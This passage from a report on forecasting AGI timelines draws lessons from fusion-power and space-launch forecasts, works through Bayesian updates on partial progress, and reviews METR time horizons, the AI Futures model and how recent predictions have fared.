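Here the gain, Q, is measured against all the heating power delivered, including any that the plasma doesn't absorb. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heating system turns half the electricity it uses into heating power. The plant needs a gain of 4 to run itself. At a gain of 20, it sends out 3.2 times as much electricity as it uses. If it instead uses lasers that turn 10% of their electricity into light, it needs a gain of 24 to run itself and about 100 for a similar surplus. These efficiencies are illustrative, but the results match Wurzel and Hsu's estimate that practical fusion probably needs a gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. The gain from NIF's best shot is about 1/24 of the laser figure.

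ITER's goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) adds that operation may require another 300 megawatts of electricity, and that ITER will not generate electricity. A plant that converted the combined 550 megawatts of heat to electricity at 40% efficiency would produce 220 megawatts, less than the 300 that operation may require.

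No formula gives the threshold at which fusion electricity becomes affordable. Besides energy gain, affordability depends on materials, maintenance, fuel supply and regulation, which Wurzel and Hsu consider equally important. Most private companies have chosen designs with weaker demonstrated plasma performance because they expect those designs to be cheaper or more acceptable to the public. The same distinction between technical performance and affordability applies to AI forecasts when the target is a system that does human work at the cost of human labor.

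### The 1976 plan and its budgets

The 1976 *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, from the US energy research agency ERDA, forecast the date of a demonstration plant under five levels of funding.

| Funding | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research | Possibly never | – |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
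| Aggressive (reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The accelerated programme costs less in total than the slower ones because it has fewer years of running costs. ERDA also varied the assumed technical results. With aggressive funding, the tokamak dates ranged from 1995 in the optimistic case to 2005 in the pessimistic one. The planners therefore expected funding to affect the date more than technical results would.

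Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a 20-year, $20 billion fusion effort, but the government never carried it out, as Dean (2004) recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. Funding had risen in the late 1970s, but cuts during the 1980s brought it back to about its 1976 level. In 1990, the magnetic fusion budget was $318 million, or roughly $160 million in 1978 dollars, whereas ERDA had planned $746 million for that year in the aggressive case and $613 million in the moderately expanding one. By then the programme was closest to the scenario for which ERDA gave no date.

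In 1990 a government panel tried again, recommending 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant. It assumed that the budget would reach $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut the budget to $244 million in 1996, and later ordered the shutdown of TFTR. The programme then dropped its target date.

A project can be very late even when it is funded and has a known physical goal. The US spent billions of dollars building NIF, and in 2004 the aim was to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. NIF reached breakeven 12 years later than that. The 1976 forecast, by contrast, is mainly evidence about the danger of assuming a budget.

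### ITER's changing schedule

ITER's forecasts kept moving even after construction began in 2010.

| Schedule | Start of operation | Start with deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2016 or 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

ITER's original start date was 2016 according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, but 2018 according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. Between 2010 and 2024, the planned date for using deuterium-tritium fuel moved back by 12 years, so the remaining wait fell only from about 17 years to 15.

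Part of the change since 2016 comes from redefining the first milestone. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 was to be a brief test at less than a hundredth of the full current, whereas the 2034 start involves a much more complete machine. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) puts the delay in reaching full magnetic energy at about three years, from 2033 to 2036, and attributes it to the pandemic, faulty components and overly optimistic planning.

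The schedule may not keep slipping at the old rate. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of the 2024 plan. In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months early. Europe had finished making its last section of the vacuum vessel by October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

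### Fifty years without a plant

Private companies now give much earlier dates than ITER does. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion and TAE Technologies all promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. But *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) notes that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

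A forecaster can compare these promises with an update on past failure. ERDA's 1976 plan had a reference date of 1998, 22 years later. Suppose four forecasters in 1976 had different priors for the wait until a demonstration plant, all with a median of 22 years. By late 2026, all four have seen 50 years without one.

| Prior with a median of 22 years | Chance of no plant by 2026 | Median remaining wait | Chance of a plant by late 2036 |
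|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 8 years) | 0.02% | 1.4 years | Over 99% |
| Lognormal (σ = 0.5) | 5% | 8.5 years | 55% |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 21% | 28 years | 23% |
| Shifted Pareto | 31% | 72 years | 12% |

Under the normal prior, a plant is almost certain within a decade, but the actual history had only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of occurring. A forecaster who started with equal weight on all four priors would now put almost no weight on the normal, 9% on the narrower lognormal, 37% on the wider lognormal and 54% on the Pareto. The combined chance of a plant is about 13% by late 2032 and 20% by late 2036, and the median date is around 2065.

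The 20% estimate is much more pessimistic than the companies' targets. It leaves out NIF's success and recent investment, which are both reasons to raise it. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news. Even so, much of the gap between 20% and the companies' confidence should remain until one of them demonstrates net electricity.

The result also changes if the forecaster counts money instead of years. Suppose US spending on magnetic fusion has averaged $150 million a year in 1978 dollars, close to the 1990 level, with higher budgets before then and lower ones after the cuts of the 1990s. Fifty years at that rate comes to $7.5 billion, about half the cost of the aggressive programme. Under a lognormal prior over spending with a median of $15.5 billion and σ = 0.5, the chance of no plant by now would have been 93%, compared with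 5% for the same prior over years. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether ERDA was right about the technology. The calculation ignores foreign and private spending, and money that only keeps laboratories open produces less progress than money for new machines. But it shows why AI forecasters who expect compute to drive progress should count compute, not just years.

### Counting rocket launches

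A rocket launch usually has a clear result within minutes or hours, and most rockets in regular use have both successes and failures on record. Forecasters can use such a record to estimate a success rate, whereas a record with no successes only lets them put an upper limit on it.

Suppose a new rocket has succeeded in three of its first five flights. Laplace's rule adds one virtual success and one virtual failure, so the estimated chance of success on the next flight is 4/7, or 57%. A forecaster who starts from the record of established rockets instead adds 18 virtual successes and two virtual failures, which gives 21/25, or 84%. If the rocket reaches 47 successes in 50 flights, the two estimates become 92% and 93%. The prior's large effect on the early estimate nearly disappears once there are enough results.

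Engineers therefore need to take special care when estimating the risk of the earliest flights. In *Probability of infancy problems for space launch vehicles*, Guikema and Paté-Cornell (2005) studied failures in rockets' first five launches, combining Bayesian and frequentist statistics to estimate reliability before a long record exists. The other main approach calculates a rocket's risk from the risks of its parts. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) report that new rockets have failed significantly more often in early flights than such models predicted. The models usually describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed many of its original faults.

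The Aerospace Corporation finds the same pattern in more than 800 US and European launches. Experience with a family of rockets is one of the strongest influences on its reliability.

One simple way to model this learning is to let the expected number of failures in the first n flights grow as a power of n:

expected failures = a × n^b

When b is below 1, later flights are safer. If a and b are both 0.5, the first flight has a 50% chance of failure, the expected number of failures in the first hundred flights is five, and the hundredth flight has a 2.5% chance of failure. Laplace's rule doesn't account for the order of the results, so after five failures in a hundred flights it would give a 5.9% risk for the next one, more than twice the true figure. A model of the mature rocket would be accurate for the hundredth flight but would underestimate the risk of the first by a factor of 20.

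SpaceX learned from the early failures of its first rocket, Falcon 1. The first three launches failed, so Laplace's rule gives the fourth a 20% chance of success. But SpaceX had found and corrected a different cause for each failure, and the fourth launch, in September 2008, reached orbit. The corrections were a good reason to expect a chance higher than 20%, though the success alone doesn't prove that it was higher.

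AI developers also learn between attempts, but their failures are harder to diagnose. Engineers can often trace a rocket failure to a broken part. A model that falls short of AGI may have many weaknesses, and its developers may not know whether more compute would fix them. The learning curve for rockets therefore supports the idea that later attempts are more likely to succeed, but it doesn't show how quickly the chances improve for AI.

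### One failure after many successes

The Space Shuttle shows that a run of identical results can be weak evidence about the chance of failure. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. The chance of that record was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so it favoured the managers' estimate by only 1.3 to 1.

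The loss on the 25th flight was a thousand times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers'. Together, the 25 flights favour the engineers' figure by almost 800 to 1. Even someone who had been 99% sure that the managers were right should then have been about 89% sure that the engineers were. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in about 68.

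On the usual reading, AI has had only failures so far. One success would resolve far more uncertainty than another decade of failures, just as one failure would have been more informative than further successes after the first 24 Shuttle flights, which all succeeded.

### Forecasts for the Shuttle and Starship

Launch reliability involves repeated attempts with much the same design. Launch costs are closer to the compute problem, because developers are trying to reach a level that nobody has reached.

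When President Nixon approved the Shuttle in 1972, NASA expected it to fly in 1978 and to cost about $10.5 million per flight in 1971 dollars, or about $57 million in 2010 dollars. It first flew in April 1981, and the average cost over the whole programme was about $1.5 billion per flight in 2010 dollars. At the planned capacity of 29.5 tonnes, that is about $51,000 per kilogram, compared with a forecast of about $1,900.

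The Shuttle was three years late, but its cost was 26 times the estimate. NASA had expected to spread the fixed costs over around 50 flights a year, and the Shuttle never made more than nine. It also needed far more work between flights than its designers had hoped.

By the late 2010s, a different rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, had come close to the promised cost, with a list price of about $2,700 per kilogram at full capacity. Although the list price doesn't measure SpaceX's own costs, it suggests that the forecast was right that such cheap launches were possible but wrong about the Shuttle and the date. NIF similarly reached breakeven before any tokamak did. A forecaster who follows only the leading approach can therefore misjudge when someone will pass a threshold.

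Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, has also missed its early dates. In September 2019, Elon Musk said SpaceX would try to reach orbit in less than six months. The full rocket first flew in April 2023 and exploded during the test. Starship first approached orbital speed in March 2024. In February 2022, Musk was confident that a launch would cost less than $10 million within two or three years. When that deadline passed in early 2025, Starship was still making test flights and had not carried a customer's payload to orbit.

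Starship and ITER have both run late, but Starship's frequent test flights give outsiders more evidence for revising a forecast. SpaceX made 11 test flights between April 2023 and October 2025, and could change the design after each one. ITER's builders will wait until 2034 for the first results from their complete machine.

### The debate about AGI and fusion

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* gave three reasons for thinking that AGI was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. Scientists fully understood the physical laws behind fusion but had no agreed theory of AGI. They agreed that the blueprint for a fusion reactor would work, whereas the general view was that existing AI designs would not produce AGI at any scale. Governments had committed tens of billions of dollars to fusion, while the largest AI projects cost only tens of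 millions.

One commenter answered that experts have tended to underestimate how long fusion would take and overestimate how long AI progress would take. The user objected that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century. Both can be right, because the commenter was also counting progress in narrower kinds of AI.

Another commenter disputed the premises, arguing that scientists have no consensus that tokamaks will provide useful energy, and that the cost of ITER should be compared with AI researchers' total hardware spending over a similar period, not with the cost of training one model. The user replied that about 99% of people who have studied fusion would expect a tokamak to be able to produce more energy than it consumes. This is an argument for scientific breakeven, but the original claim was about commercial power, which needs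 a much higher gain and an acceptable price.

A third reply was that a clear plan may not mean early arrival. In the 1930s, Hitler planned a European railway with tracks three metres apart, which needed no dramatic new technology. Nobody built it, but people have since landed on the Moon and invented smartphones. This example is weak evidence about AI, but it fits the history of the 1976 fusion plan, which set out a fairly detailed path to a power plant and was not funded.

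Commenters also disagreed about whether nature makes either goal look easy. One offered two opposing comparisons, neither of which gives a date. The commenter first pointed out that uncontrolled fusion has existed for decades in bombs, and suggested that AGI might resemble a bomb more than a reactor because it would sustain itself once achieved. The commenter then argued the opposite, that fusion arises spontaneously in stars, while nobody has observed any intelligence beyond Earth.

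The post's premise about money has since reversed. Private fusion companies have received almost $10 billion over the past decade, according to Gibney, while Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Progress over the past few years has also made it much harder to defend the premise that scaling existing designs cannot work. If GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, as OpenAI says it likely does, the post's conclusion was wrong, since no fusion plant yet supplies electricity. If it does not, the lack of a theory of AGI is still a good reason to use a wide prior for when AGI will arrive, but not to center that prior on late dates.

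### Where the comparisons hold

The two histories resemble AI in different respects.

| Question | Fusion | Space launch | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threshold known? | Yes for breakeven, no for affordable power | Yes for reaching orbit, no for the design that makes it cheap | No |
| Does the main input keep growing? | US funding fell far below plan, and the tokamak record has stood since 1995 | The Shuttle flew much less than planned, but SpaceX flies often | Training compute grows about fivefold a year |
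| Are attempts cheap and frequent? | Laser shots are frequent, but large new machines take decades | Far more frequent than new fusion reactors | Record training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but developers start new ones every year |
| Did funding match the forecast? | No, it was much lower | The Shuttle received enough to fly, but not the expected traffic | No, it grew faster than the forecasting tournament expected |

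Fusion is a poor guide to how fast AI will progress while investment is rising. Fusion was long delayed partly because it received less money than forecasters expected, while some AI forecasters expected too little spending. Forecasters misjudged fusion funding even though the physics was known, so even a perfect estimate of the compute requirement would not give a reliable date.

Fusion is more useful as a warning about what happens if growth stops. In the running example, the required compute has a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and training runs of up to 5×10^26 FLOP have failed. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year for three more years, the chance of reaching the requirement is 83%. If growth continues for one year and then stops permanently, the chance is 30%. In the other 70% of cases, the situation would resemble that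 of tokamaks after 1995, when the threshold seemed only a few years away but there was no larger machine to reach it.

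## What partial progress adds, and how the forecasts have fared

The forecasting method records only whether a training run produced the system in question. A model that can barely write a sentence and one that does nine tenths of an expert's work both count as failures. If developers trained both with the same compute, truncation would give the same posterior after either failure. Most forecasters therefore also look at how close the failed models came to the required system.

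### What a near-success is worth

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 50% chance that AGI would take at most a century, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it would take far longer. The chance of seeing no AGI in the first 70 years was 30% in the first case and 100% in the second. The probability that AGI takes at most a century therefore falls from 50% to 23%.

The forecaster then sees an AI system that does most of a broad set of expert tasks well. They judge that such a system had a 60% chance of existing by now if AGI takes at most a century, but only a 5% chance if it takes far longer. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 12:

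0.30 × (0.60 / 0.05) = 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 are a probability of 78%. The chance of AGI in the next ten years, a third of the remaining 30, rises from 8% to 26%, so this one observation more than reverses the effect of seventy years of failure.

The result depends heavily on the 5%. If near-successes often appear while the goal is still far away, and the right figure is 40%, the probability of "at most a century" rises only to 31%. Tokamaks show how a near-success can mislead, because in 1995 their record seemed about three years from ignition and then stood for three decades. Ten benchmarks that test much the same skill also provide an amount of evidence closer to one observation than to ten.

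### METR's task lengths

The best-known measure of partial progress is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, which take people between one second and 30 hours. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

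P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The analysts choose h and β to fit each model's results. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

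The first two values below come from Kwa and colleagues, the third from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the last two from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
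| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Extrapolating that trend, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from o3's horizon takes 6.5 doublings, which is 3.7 years at the old rate, or 2.2 years if the horizon doubles every four months, as some forecasters now estimate.

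A one-month horizon would not mean that AI can do any job for a month. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty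 for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same objection to every existing measure of AI capability, since none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

The tasks are also now too short to measure the best models well. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

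METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

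### Linking task length to compute

To include this evidence in a compute-based forecast, a forecaster would want to know how much each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon. That requires models with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, and Costa found only seven among the 62 systems in the August 2026 audit. Compute estimates existed for 43 systems and horizons for 26. All 26 systems with horizons are closed models, and most of them have no compute estimate.

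A line through seven points cannot show whether the gains came from training compute, better algorithms, better data or more computation when the model answers. The overlap could be somewhat larger than seven. METR's page lists measurements from 2025 for open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, so their absence from the audit partly reflects which systems and which version of the measure Costa included. Adding them would not help with the closed models of 2026, because the compute figures for those models are missing.

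Changing the set of tasks also changes the scale. Across seven models that METR measured with both sets, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. METR's programme also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. An error in its tasks would affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmation of the trend.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures model simulates how effective compute improves AI and how better AI then speeds up the research that raises effective compute. Like Cotra's model, it needs a compute requirement, in this case for the coding milestone described earlier, which the AI Futures team calls Automated Coder. The team estimates this requirement by extrapolating a measure of progress to the level it thinks corresponds to the milestone, rather than deriving it from the brain.

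At first the team used only METR's time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other measures, coding speed-up and revenue.

| Measure | Level that counts as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | An 80% horizon of one year, in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate | Perhaps no finite length is enough |
| Coding speed-up | About 20-fold, in Kokotajlo's estimate | Estimates of today's speed-up differ widely |
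| Revenue of the leading AI company | Each forecaster's guess | Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute serves customers |

The level a forecaster assumes is required can change as much as the evidence does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's measure had grown faster and partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

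The team gives the most weight to coding speed-up, because the level that counts as success is clearer. In a simple version of the calculation, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If u is today's speed-up, U the required one and d the doubling time, then:

wait = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, reaching 20-fold would take 21 months, until about May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up in an April survey, and starting from that figure would shorten the wait to 13 months. An earlier METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

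The team notes that revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, but the team expects future revenue growth to be slower than tenfold a year.

The next, much larger update came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

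Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive distribution. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

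Filtering simulations in this way is a Bayesian update on partial progress, and it moved the forecast further than any recent failure could have. But the update depends on the 1.7 figure being correct. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation or the model's structure may be wrong, and if either is, the remaining simulations are a poor guide. METR's estimate on the benchmark index falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when METR includes models from all developers. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

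### How earlier forecasts have fared

None of the main forecasts made success nearly certain by a date that has already passed. Davidson's central forecast gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, or 4.6% if it had not arrived by 2025. Together these figures imply about a 96% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2025. The published version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the forecasting contest that Hadshar compared with Epoch AI's model, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 and the experts gave it 16%.

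Suppose, for illustration, that Epoch AI's model had given a 25% chance of success by the end of 2026 and Davidson's had given 4%. If neither system has arrived by then, Epoch AI's model gave that outcome a 75% chance and Davidson's gave it 96%, so the result favours Davidson's model by only 1.3 to 1. If neither has arrived by 2030, the ratio is still only about 2.2 to 1. A success by the end of 2026 would have favoured Epoch AI's model by about 6 to 1. A wide distribution makes failure by almost any early date fairly likely, so such a failure does little to test it.

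Predictions about inputs can be checked much sooner, and the tournament's participants predicted spending badly. The superforecasters predicted that the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. The experts predicted $60 million, which only matched Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. The long-run forecasts look worse. Even at 11% a year, the faster of the superforecasters' implied growth rates, spending would rise from $35 million to only about $530 million by 2050, and the most expensive run already costs hundreds of millions.

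To explain their low numbers, one team of forecasters wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", while others expected a shortage of training data or thought the period of easy money had ended. The tournament's forecasts for algorithmic progress, at 0.09 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, were also well below Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. That comparison is less fair, because the question covered only image classification, and some forecasters doubted that anyone would keep working on its efficiency.

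These errors show that the tournament's participants underestimated how fast compute would grow. Their low probabilities for transformative AI were not necessarily wrong, because those also depended on how much compute they thought transformative AI would require and how they expected AI to affect economic growth.

Predictions about capability are a more direct test of whether AI is approaching the target. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that METR's longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR published the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20. In about five weeks, the record had risen from 5 hours to 12, which is more than half of the predicted increase when measured in doublings. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The forecast later became harder to score because the older tasks don't give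 reliable results for horizons as long as 24 hours.

A forecast of how well models work without writing out their reasoning also underestimated progress. Its median prediction was a 30-minute time horizon by the end of the decade, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

At least one forecast has been too aggressive rather than too cautious. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

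Partial evidence can also move a forecast in both directions within a year. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before. Redwood Research's later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, corrected an underestimate. On software tasks that are easy to check, AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, rather than the expected four times.

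### Has success already happened?

In 2026 it is harder to say that every attempt so far has failed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL, two famous open problems in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* in October. METR's assessment suggests that AI already considerably speeds up research at Anthropic. Someone in 1956 who heard only these facts would probably have assumed that the project had succeeded.

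The case against is that AI still does some work badly. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument from data on work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Redwood Research estimates a gap of only two or three times between METR's tasks and typical tasks at AI companies. Part of Naam's larger gap may come from extrapolating beyond what METR has measured.

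Whether success has happened therefore depends on the target:

| Target | What would count | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, in the forecasters' sense | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as people | Probably not, because of tasks that need judgement |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company prefers AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | No |
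| Transformative AI, in the tournament | World output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 15% | No |

AI has clearly not succeeded yet if success is defined by economic growth, but whether an existing system counts as AGI is now a matter of judgement. A forecaster can assign a probability to that instead of assuming an answer. In the running example, the chance of success within the next order of magnitude of compute was 25%, given no success so far. If there is a 20% chance that an existing system already qualifies, the chance of having AGI by the end of that step is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%.

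### Forecasts in late 2026

Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Earlier in 2026, Ord reported a forecast in which Kokotajlo, one of the group, gave a similar milestone only about a 10% chance of arriving within a year.

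The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised a forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics.

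The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Ord's median for transformative AI is close to that date, at 12 years away. But repeating Davidson's calculation for 2026 still gives only about a 5% chance of AGI by 2036.

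Much of this spread comes from different views on how far progress in checkable work will carry over to other work. Developers can train models by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in those two fields and warns that it may be weaker elsewhere. If automating AI research mostly takes skills that can be trained this way, dates like 2027 are plausible, and the automated researchers could then help overcome the remaining weaknesses. If it depends on choosing good research directions, where results take months to judge, the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence of a near-success, and a forecast like Erdil's is easier to defend.
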